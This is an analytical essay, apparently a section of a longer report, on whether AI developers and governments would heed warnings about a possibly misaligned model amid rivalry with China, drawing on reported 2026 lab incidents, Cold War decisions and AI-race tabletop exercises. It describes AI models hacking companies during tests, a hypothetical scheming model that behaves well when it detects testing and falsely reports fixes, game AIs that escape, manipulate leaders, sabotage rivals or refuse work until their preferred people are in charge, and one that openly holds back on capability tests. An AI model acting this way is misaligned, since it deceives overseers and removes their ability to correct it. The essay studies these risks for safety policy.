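Google was slower to disclose its own incident. On 18 September it reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. By late October it had released a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked first. Google may have tightened its tests in the meantime, and the release is little evidence of what it was doing in its internal research. Still, OpenAI had just cancelled a model, and Google, an American competitor, was moving ahead.

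Meta had its own incident in August, when its Muse model hacked another company during a test. That month, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic introduced updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, only three weeks before it revealed its hold on general releases.

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop.

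Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. Both could be true if the employees feared what the models might do but nothing had yet gone wrong. If executives heard those fears about a specific model and kept using it for research on much the same schedule, that would count as overriding a warning. Outsiders don't know which models the employees meant, or what the companies have since done with them.

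### Which rivals the companies named

The companies' known decisions are easier to classify:

| Company and date | What it stopped | Type of response | Rival in its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Nothing | Override by on-call staff | None |
| OpenAI, 5–7 July | Hacking tests, for about two days | Partial response | None |
| OpenAI, late July | The research model and its derivatives | Pause | None |
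| OpenAI, July–August | Some training for two weeks, its largest run for longer | Partial response | None |
| Anthropic, July–August | Hacking tests, and riskier training for several weeks | Partial response | The industry in general |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pause | Other laboratories, no country given |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Partial response | None |
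| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, general releases and full internal use of one model | Partial response, with no specific warning | American companies and China |

Only Amodei's explanation mentions China, and he uses it to argue against stopping AI development altogether. Rivalry with China did not prevent a six-week delay. This fits the view that American competitors influence executives' everyday decisions more than China does. But companies have little reason to bring up China when announcing a safety measure, and executives mention it more often when resisting one. The table also contains no case in which a company had to give up its most useful model for months, when China would matter more.

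### Safeguards that depend on competitors

All three leading American developers say in their published policies that a competitor's behaviour could affect their own precautions.

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In August 2026, it said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

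In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presents its protections as recommendations for the whole industry. It says they would do society little good if only one company used them, and that Google's adherence may depend on whether others "adopt similar protocols".

In February 2026, Axios reports, Anthropic dropped a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the world could become less safe if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others continued with weaker protections. Firstpost quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The October 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its required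 safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without them.

These clauses concern the threshold rule's s, the chance that someone else's AI causes the catastrophe after a pause. The policies don't specify the rival's nationality, so a careless release by Meta could justify a lower standard as easily as one by DeepSeek, and a company could invoke its clause even if China had no AI industry.

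A company may pause even if its policy permits it to continue. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it stopped some training in the summer and postponed a new model in the autumn. A company could also break a firm promise under enough pressure.

OpenAI has proposed that laboratories share safety standards. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they often made safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were being as careful. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that they want every developer to show it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each new threshold of capability, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. If American companies adopted such standards, they could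 no longer cite one another as a reason to relax their safeguards, but they could still cite DeepSeek unless Chinese developers adopted the standards too.

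## How past leaders weighed safety warnings against a rival

No AI company has yet had to give up its best model for months while a rival caught up. Cold War leaders faced choices closer to this, and historians can now read many of their papers. In each case here, a technical warning reached leaders who thought a rival was close, though a few cases fit this description only loosely. Chernobyl and the Szilard petition don't fit, because those warnings didn't reach some of the people who needed them.

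### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials had expected. The physicist Edward Teller and others wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb would set off the fusion of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to do it.

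None of the eight advisers who met in October 1949 favoured developing the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that it would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. Robert Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the United States should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to first invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought a country that broke the pledge would have to test the bomb, and that other countries could probably detect the test. Both groups believed the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with the atomic bombs it already had.

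The warning was nearly unanimous and came from some of the country's best physicists. But it was mostly about what the weapon would do if it worked, including slaughtering civilians and spreading radioactivity, so officials could accept all the physics and still want the bomb.

Many of Truman's advisers cited the Soviet threat in arguing for the hydrogen bomb. The historians Galison and Bernstein quote the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner, suggested that the Soviets might already be ahead. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see how anyone would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved the programme in a seven-minute meeting. In a poll taken around that day, 73% supported building the bomb,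 but about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviets first, which Truman did not do.

Rivalry played a larger part in this decision than in most others. The advisers had supported slow research on the Super since early 1947, and the demand for a crash programme came only after the Soviet test. Domestic politics also mattered, since Acheson's critics already blamed him for "losing" China to communism, but that pressure came from the same rivalry.

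Truman had formally approved only enough work to find out whether the bomb was possible. Acheson wanted to state that production would be a separate decision, but gave way when the defence secretary objected. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy paper that Truman ordered the same day, quotes the question of whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". The programme had done so within six weeks. After learning that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviets, Truman secretly approved preparations for production on 10 March, before anyone knew how to make the bomb work. A committee that kept Agent-4 running only for further tests might find it equally hard to stop at testing.

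The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later considered what might have happened if Truman had refused to pursue the bomb. He concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers who opposed it had been basically correct. They were probably right that atomic bombs would have been enough to deter an attack. But Oppenheimer had also told a colleague that the Soviets would not build a hydrogen bomb if the Americans didn't, and Soviet physicists had been working on one since 1948.

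The advice was later used against Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes him conceding that the majority had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort. Other scientists could see that they might be punished for giving unwelcome advice about a rival's weapon.

### Soyuz 1 and the Apollo fire

In April 1967 the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, a new type of spacecraft that had failed all three of its uncrewed tests. According to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, the first failed to point the right way for re-entry and was lost, the second ended in an explosion that wrecked the launch pad, and the third, which had a hole in its heat shield, sank in a lake.

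The Soviets had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, during which the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. Party leaders also wanted a success near May Day in the revolution's fiftieth anniversary year. Most of the engineers the managers consulted recommended a crewed flight, but at least three senior people objected and were outvoted.

One of the three, Ivan Prudnikov, thought the new heat shield needed more testing, but it held. According to the second part of The Space Review's account, the main parachute jammed in its container and the reserve tangled, so Komarov hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour. None of the objectors had foreseen this. The official investigation concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the parachute container. The earlier failures had helped to hide the fault, because two of the test craft failed before opening a parachute and the hole in the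 third had let the air out. The objectors were right that the craft was not ready but wrong about the reason. Managers who insisted on knowing exactly what would fail before delaying the flight would have launched anyway.

The book *Starman* tells a more dramatic version of the story, in which Yuri Gagarin wrote a memo calling for a postponement and gave it to a KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, after which it was suppressed. Historians consider much of the book's account grossly inaccurate, according to Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*. Gizmodo reports doubts about whether the book's writers ever met Russayev, along with a rebuttal by Asif Siddiqi, who also wrote the Space Review account. SpaceNews carries a reply from the writers' side, which says that a contact sent Russayev to them. Even if the memo never existed, the people who approved the launch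 knew about the three failed flights.

NASA had overridden a warning from one of its contractors. In 1966 an executive at General Electric wrote to the manager of the Apollo spacecraft about the danger of fire in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA kept the pure oxygen, which it had used safely on earlier spacecraft. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad.

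NASA then flew no astronauts for more than 20 months, even though it had promised to land on the Moon by the end of the decade and believed the Soviets might get there first. Its engineers fitted a hatch that opened quickly, removed flammable materials and changed the mixture of gases in the cabin at launch.

The fire had less effect in Moscow. In March 1967 Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training cosmonauts, told a Polish radio station that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviets were in no such hurry. The Soviets stopped crewed flights only after Komarov died the following month, and they didn't resume them for 18 months. AI companies have done a little better so far, since Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

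NASA soon took another large risk. The Saturn V rocket shook violently on its second uncrewed flight, in April 1968, and three of its engines failed. That August George Low, who now managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed that the rocket's next flight carry a crew to the Moon. The lunar lander was late, so a flight without it would save time. The CIA had also warned that the Soviets might send cosmonauts around the Moon by the end of the year. Engineers believed they had fixed the rocket, but they had tested the repairs only on the ground.

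NASA waited until another crew had tested the redesigned spacecraft in Earth orbit, then launched Apollo 8 in December. The flight succeeded, but it had no lander to use as a lifeboat, which the Apollo 13 crew needed 16 months later. Lawfare's introduction to an interview with a writer on the Soviet space programme contrasts that programme's haphazard methods with NASA's comparative caution. Apollo 8 weakens this contrast, although NASA had at least responded to the warning before the flight.

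### Known faults in American bombs

The longest delay concerned weapons the United States already had. In 1973 Bob Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that a fire or crash might defeat the safety devices in many of the nuclear bombs and missiles that aircraft carried. Sandia had recently developed a remedy. Two switches called strong links would close only when they received particular signals, and a component called a weak link would fail early in a fire and cut the circuit.

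The first opposition to refitting the bombs came from Sandia's own managers. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that two vice presidents argued that refitting would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, nevertheless wrote to the government in November 1974 to recommend retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four others over the next decade. Until then, he wanted the defence secretary to be told of the risk, and aircraft to carry those weapons on high alert only when national security absolutely required it.

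Stevens, who was not neutral because he had led the work on the new safety design, describes most of the response as "delaying actions" in the form of demands for more studies. A panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell reached a similar conclusion in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The panel was concerned that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended. It also cited an earlier review that called it "distressing" that the government had identified technical fixes in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

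The warning was specific and came from people who knew the weapons. In 1968 the government had set a standard that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident should be no more than one in a million. Many older weapons in the stockpile did not meet the newer design criteria.

Competition with the Soviet Union was part of the reason. The Drell panel found that the military had put the power and range of its weapons first, and had spent its limited improvement budget on new weapons. A safer kind of explosive contained only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it made warheads heavier. But the vice presidents' concerns about Sandia's reputation and research budget could have arisen without a Soviet threat.

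No accident with an American nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called that record perfect in 1990. The Drell panel warned against letting a "successful—and lucky" record justify complacency, though someone judging only by results could conclude that the delay did no harm. The panel wanted the burden of proof reversed, so that in a dispute someone would have to show that a weapon was safe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts applies the same idea on a small scale.

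Even in 1990 officials did not accept every criticism. Dick Cheney, then the defence secretary, called the W88 "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed" (Los Angeles Times, 1990), although this new submarine missile warhead lacked the safer explosive. Most of the panel's concerns had been resolved by the mid-1990s, largely because the government had retired old weapons, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The collapse of the Soviet Union had made those weapons much easier to give up.

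### Stopping nuclear tests and renouncing germ weapons

In 1958, amid warnings about fallout, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 had sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. By 1958 scientists had shown that radioactive strontium from tests was reaching people's bones around the world, although they disagreed about how many people it would harm.

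President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviets did the same. Both countries hurried through many tests beforehand, and the Soviets carried out two more in the first days of November. The moratorium then lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet tests that autumn included the largest explosion ever made, but in 1963 the two countries agreed to a permanent ban on tests above ground.

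The Americans gave up relatively little by halting nuclear tests. Eisenhower's scientific advisers thought the United States was ahead in warhead design, so a halt might preserve its lead. Experts from both sides had also concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. If the Soviets broke their word, the Americans would probably find out and could soon resume their own tests, as they later did.

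The moratorium also allowed some safety work. Scientists at Los Alamos feared that certain new warheads might produce a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive went off at a single point. Eisenhower let them investigate through dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields. A pause in using a model like Agent-4 would need a similar exception, because researchers would have to run the model to study it.

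President Nixon went further in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons altogether and limited American research to defence. His advisers had warned that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, might infect the side using them, and could be copied cheaply by poorer countries. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, supported giving them up, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some capability. The public was already uneasy because thousands of sheep had died near an army proving ground in Utah the year before, although that accident involved nerve gas rather than germs.

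Nixon's advisers knew little about the Soviet programme, so this case fits the rule less well than the others. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had not copied American restraint, and there was still a danger that a careless rival would cause a disaster, which is s in the threshold rule. But the United States lost little by its restraint, because its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack.

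Of these weapons, biological ones are the most like a misaligned AI, because they might infect their owner's troops. Nixon's decision so supports Rendall and colleagues' point that leaders have less reason to want a weapon they can't control. The main difference is that biological weapons had never been very useful to the United States, whereas Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research.

### A danger that scientists could calculate

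In 1942 Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere by starting a runaway fusion reaction in its nitrogen. The Americans feared that Germany was ahead of them, so they had a strong reason to press on. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the work, and the physicist Hans Bethe soon found that such a reaction was extremely unlikely because heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

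Los Alamos scientists checked the argument further before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. They had answered the warning before they went ahead, so this was not an override. Germany's surrender in May had also made it easier to be patient. Their full written analysis appeared only in 1946 and still recommended more work, but its main conclusion followed from well-understood physics.

The advisers of 1949 pointed out that the hydrogen bomb was different, because nobody could be sure a design would work without testing it. Misalignment is even harder to assess, because no theory gives an upper limit on the chance that a model is scheming, and a test may mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested.

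### What separates the two groups

| Case | Strength of warning | Rival's apparent position | Harm seen beforehand | Substitute | Decision and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Nearly unanimous, largely moral | Catching up fast | None from this weapon | Atomic bombs | Went ahead; both sides had it by 1955 |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Three failed tests, few objectors | Ahead | No Soyuz deaths | Another uncrewed flight | Went ahead; cosmonaut died |
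| Bomb safety, 1974–90 | Specific, from the designers | Roughly level | Plutonium spread in crashes | Refitted bombs | Delayed a decade; no nuclear accident |
| Apollo after the fire, 1967–68 | Proven by the fire | Close | Three deaths | None needed | Paused 20 months; craft improved |
| Apollo 8, 1968 | Rocket faults, apparently fixed | Close to a lunar flight | None from this rocket | Flight in Earth orbit | Went ahead; succeeded |
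| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Good on fallout, disputed on deaths | Behind in warheads | Illness and one death | Tested designs | Paused 34 months; Soviets resumed first |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Good on unreliability | Largely unknown | Dead sheep, from nerve gas | Nuclear weapons | Gave them up; Soviets expanded theirs |
| Trinity, 1942–45 | Theoretical | Feared ahead, then defeated | None | None | Went ahead after analysis; safe |

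The clearest difference is that visible harm preceded each decision to hold back. People or animals had died each time, and both space programmes stopped only after losing a crew. The bomb safety case partly fits this pattern. In 1966 and 1968 American bombers crashed in Spain and Greenland, and the conventional explosives in their bombs scattered plutonium. The air force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after the second crash, but repairs to the bombs themselves, which had not caused a nuclear explosion, came much later.

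Having a substitute for a weapon was not enough on its own to make leaders give it up. In 1949, Truman's advisers proposed relying on atomic bombs instead of the hydrogen bomb. Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the committee, estimated that each hydrogen bomb would use material and reactor time that could make eight atomic bombs, and that about thirty atomic bombs could destroy the same target. Once other costs were included, he reckoned, the hydrogen bomb was only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed. The Joint Chiefs wanted it anyway. In 1969 the same substitute was available, but the defence secretary doubted that the weapon in question was worth having. The opinion of the people who would use a weapon seems to have mattered more than whether they could manage without it.

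Having time also helped leaders heed warnings. NASA could spend 20 months on repairs and still meet its deadline, and Eisenhower had fresh test results to work with. The Soviet space managers were behind and had an anniversary deadline. American leaders in 1950 still had far more atomic bombs than the Soviets, but they feared how quickly the gap was closing.

All these leaders had a rival, so rivalry alone can't explain why some held back. In terms of the threshold rule, Eisenhower could keep r low because the Americans would probably notice if the Soviets resumed testing. Nixon could accept a Soviet lead in biological weapons because L was small. A president deciding about Agent-4 might have neither advantage.

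### Which decisions history remembers

The table can't show how often leaders overrode safety warnings, because historians write about decisions that led to a disaster, a triumph or a famous argument. When a manager quietly cancelled a dangerous test, the only record is probably a memo.

The well-known cases may overstate how often leaders overrode warnings. Suppose leaders received 100 warnings of this kind, heeded 60 and overrode 40. If half of the overrides became well known but only one in ten of the heeded warnings did, a historian would find 20 overrides and six heeded warnings. Leaders would seem to have overridden 77% of warnings instead of 40%. The well-known cases could also understate the rate, because an override that did no harm is easy to forget. Few people outside Sandia would know about the Fowler letter if nobody had investigated the weapons later.

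Histories of these decisions may also focus more on the scientists who gave warnings than on what presidents and generals were weighing. Those scientists left eloquent accounts of their warnings, and the historian Alex Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics that historians of science have a "disciplinary bias towards making scientists the center of our stories".

The eight cases are also not independent, which makes them weaker evidence than eight decisions from separate rivalries would be. Almost all come from one rivalry between two countries, and the same people appear repeatedly. Edward Teller, for example, raised the concern that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, pushed for the hydrogen bomb and campaigned against a test ban.

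### How AI differs

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares America's current lead in AI to its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. He argues that arms control came late in the Cold War because the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, whereas China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. The Soviets accepted the test moratorium while they were behind, which counts against his explanation of the Cold War delay. The moratorium gives some support to his claim about China, but it also shows that a trailing country may stop only until it has something it wants to test.

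Verifying that a rival was keeping to an AI pause would be harder than verifying a nuclear test ban. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and leaves radioactive debris, while a data centre looks much the same from outside whether or not it is running a forbidden model. A government could break an AI pause for months without anyone noticing, as the Soviets did for years with the ban on biological weapons, and it might gain much more from the secret work than they did.

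The Cold War pauses were also long by the standards of AI development. Twenty months is nearly three times the seven-month lead that American developers have over Chinese ones. Truman made his decision three months after his advisers reported, and even that seemed slow to the defence secretary, who felt that every hour counted. If AI is advancing quickly when a crisis comes, leaders might have only a week for the whole debate.

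Earlier technologies also couldn't change their behavior in response to an investigation. The flaw in the Soyuz parachute stayed hidden by bad luck, and once investigators knew where to look, it behaved the same way every time. A scheming model could behave well whenever it detected signs of testing, then report to its owners that the problem had been fixed.

Finally, a visible disaster may come too late to help. The Apollo fire killed three people, but NASA was still able to redesign the spacecraft afterward. An AI accident on that scale might have a similar effect on OpenBrain's committee, but the safety team is asking the committee to act before Agent-4 has visibly harmed anyone. Trinity's leaders also had to consider a danger to the whole world before anything had gone wrong, but they could ask a physicist to calculate whether the danger was real. When advisers warned in 1949 that the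 hydrogen bomb would threaten the future of the human race, no calculation could settle whether they were right, and Truman went ahead with the bomb.

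## What players do in exercises about an AI race

To study what leaders might do about an AI that could be deceiving them, researchers invent a crisis and ask people to act it out. These exercises address that decision more directly than Cold War history does, because no Cold War leader had to make it.

In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of governments, companies or sometimes AI systems. Each turn, a facilitator describes a situation, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator works out the consequences using written rules, dice or judgement. Someone usually takes notes, and the players often discuss afterwards what they would have done differently.

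An exercise can reveal options that nobody had written down, information that players wish they had, and plans that conflict. It is much worse at showing how often something would happen, because that takes many runs with comparable players. To show that rivalry with China caused a decision, the designers would also have to run the same crisis without a close Chinese rival.

### Intelligence Rising

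The best-documented game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, it typically lasts four to five hours and has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI. The teams divide limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. They can make agreements with one another and act in secret, and dice help decide what succeeds.

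Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) based their findings on facilitators' experience of 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A race almost always formed. The companies in the games stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. In almost every game, teams could have delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, but none ever did.

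That result is remarkable, but it isn't quite a count of overrides. A team that deployed on time with extra safeguards would have partly responded to the warning, and the safety concern may not have been that the model had aims of its own. The record is also thin, because facilitators filled in forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Even if all 17 offered the choice to delay and no team took it, the true rate of delay could plausibly be as high as about 16%, since at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no delays in 17 games (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05).

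Outcomes were better when players built trust early or paused before anyone had reached AGI. So players were sometimes willing to stop, though not at the last moment. This fits the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which the incentive to defect grows as AGI approaches. But players who built trust early may have been more cooperative to begin with, in which case starting talks earlier would help other groups less than it seemed to help these players.

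Agreements often broke down. In quite a few games, a government that was losing the race attacked the frontrunner to stop it from deploying its most powerful AI. In about a third of the more recent games, a state seized Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A committee deciding about Agent-4 might therefore have to consider what China would do if America carried on, as well as if it paused. Under the threshold rule, the risk that carrying on would provoke a war counts in favour of stopping.

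The players who represented China were generally at least as careful about safety as those who represented the United States. This is weak evidence about China, since the players were not its leaders. But it suggests that people who spend an afternoon thinking about China's position don't automatically play it as the reckless side.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game that twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played in Paris. The American team soon blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told them that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. In a later turn, when human-level AI was within reach, no team spent anything on safety research. The moderator warned the teams that a catastrophe caused by AI was now a matter of time.

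The players kept racing even though they had received a clear warning, which concerned the whole race and not a particular model. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone. The players didn't trust one another, and the leading teams had no way to check whether a rival would stop if they did.

### The AI Futures Project's exercises

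The AI Futures Project's exercises resemble the scenario more closely than Intelligence Rising does, because one player acts as the AI. That player draws the AI's goals from a set that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals, and the other players don't know which goals the AI has. About 25 of these exercises informed *AI 2027*.

There seems to be no public tally of how these exercises ended, but players have described some of them. One player compared two variants. The humans won easily in the first, in which the American president was far more worried about AI and far more competent than the players actually expected. The United States led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

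In the second variant, China's government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, while the Americans and everyone else behaved as the players thought they would in reality. This time the AIs won easily. China put its effort into safety and into catching up on computing power, but it had little to offer the United States in return for a pause.

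The player explained that the American decision matters more because the United States is ahead. China has good reason to accept a pause if the United States proposes one, because otherwise it will probably lose the race. The United States can refuse a Chinese proposal and still expect to win, if it is willing to accept some risk of an AI takeover.

In the second variant, the Americans carried on even though China wanted to stop, much like the president in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Fear that China would keep going can't fully explain that choice. But the players who ran the United States were acting out what they thought American leaders were like, so their refusal mostly reflects that opinion. In the first variant, the president's role was written to be cautious, so the exercise tested only whether a cautious president could succeed.

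Two games are also a very small sample. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively in the second game, although it started only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time.

The second game also had no clear warning for anyone to override. The AI wanted power but kept to certain ethical limits. American companies tested it mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it avoided, so the companies missed the problem. It was very persuasive, and eventually every important person was taking advice from an AI. The AIs used each dispute between humans to advance their own goals.

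In another game, the Western countries' AI was aligned but caused a false alarm. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately holding back. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. The AI's player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to make the transition to a world with AGI go smoothly. The evidence against this model was at least as alarming as the noise test on Agent-4, but a committee that shelved it would have given up a safe system.

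In a third game, the Trump administration had taken over the leading American company, and the company's AI refused to make further progress until people it trusted were in charge. Meanwhile, it was willing to sabotage China's research. This warning would confuse a president, because the model disobeying him would also be helping him keep the lead.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND, which published the study by Abraham and colleagues, runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. They are shorter than Intelligence Rising and more like a meeting than a game. In each one, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss it, then learn how it has developed and discuss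 it again.

RAND ran Two Moonshots, the scenario most focused on China, six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Players first learn from American intelligence agencies that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have built AGI already and asks the government for support.

Players wanted to know whether to believe either claim. This was sensible, given the doubts about Altman's 2017 claim that China had such a project. They also wanted to know whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They often suggested helping American companies through more investment and looser energy rules, and some proposed letting the companies use secret government data.

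Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The threshold rule would predict this split if the two groups put different values on L and C. However, Predd and colleagues don't say how many players were on each side. The scenario also apparently contained no evidence that the company's model was misaligned, and nobody had to choose whether to switch it off.

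Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, centres on misalignment. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

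The players' attitude to China depended almost entirely on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to be ready for a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, players in all four runs wanted to cooperate with China, and they wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such an emergency. They pointed out that they couldn't do both, since a country can hardly ask China to help shut down networks while preparing to fight it in the Taiwan Strait.

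This is some of the best evidence that American officials who believed an AI had gone rogue would stop treating China mainly as a rival. But the players had an easier choice than OpenBrain's committee does. People had already died, as in most of the historical cases where leaders held back. The players also had confirmation that AI agents were responsible, whereas the committee has only ambiguous test results. And the agents weren't doing anything useful for the United States, so stopping them would not have reduced its lead.

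Even then, some players in every run wanted to keep developing AI quickly, because they thought only AI could defend against attacks by AI. They also asked for ways to deter China from exploiting the crisis. So leaders who were sure that one AI system was dangerous might still want better ones and worry about what China was doing.

RAND's figures add up to 50 players, of whom only 17 were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts. Eleven of the officials were in the same run, and Smith and colleagues don't report whether that group behaved differently from the others.

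By October 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. RAND has since published two broader reports under the title *Infinite Potential*. The report on losing control of AI covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, most of them about emergencies such as cyberattacks and energy shortages. The report on economic disruption also covers 26 games, some of which may be the same, because both reports include a scenario about business and civil society. In the economic games, players feared that adopting AI fast enough to keep up with China would destabilise the United States and that slowing down would let China get ahead, and they found no easy answer.

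European officials might have a different problem in a crisis, which is deciding when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players had no agreed rule for this, so they spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. An agreed trigger, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, might have prevented that debate. It would also make it harder for a chief executive to cite uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

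### How much the exercises prove

None of these exercises combines a warning about a useful model with a comparison between a close and a distant China:

| Exercise | Runs described | Could an AI be misaligned? | Did players decide whether to keep using a suspect model? | Comparison of a close and a distant China? |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Yes | They could delay deployment | None reported |
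| AI Futures Project, two variants | 2 | Yes | A general pause was possible | No, though each government's caution varied |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | Not part of the crisis | No | No |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | Yes, and already out of control | No, since nobody controlled it | No |

A more basic objection is that designers can build a race into the rules. TIME notes that the researchers behind Intelligence Rising believe very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and that this belief is "baked into the game's rules". A team that learns at the start that the first country to build AGI will gain enormous power has a strong reason to race. If the same rules make unsafe AI almost certain to escape, a catastrophe in the game is not evidence of how likely a real one is.

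Small changes to the rules can greatly affect the outcome of a wargame. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They avoided war in the first version, and again after the designers gave one side new nuclear weapons. Then the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and that version led to nuclear war. The designers ran each version only a few times, and people may be less suggestible than AI models. But if a designer tells the American team to "win the AI race", the team may refuse to pause simply because it is following instructions.

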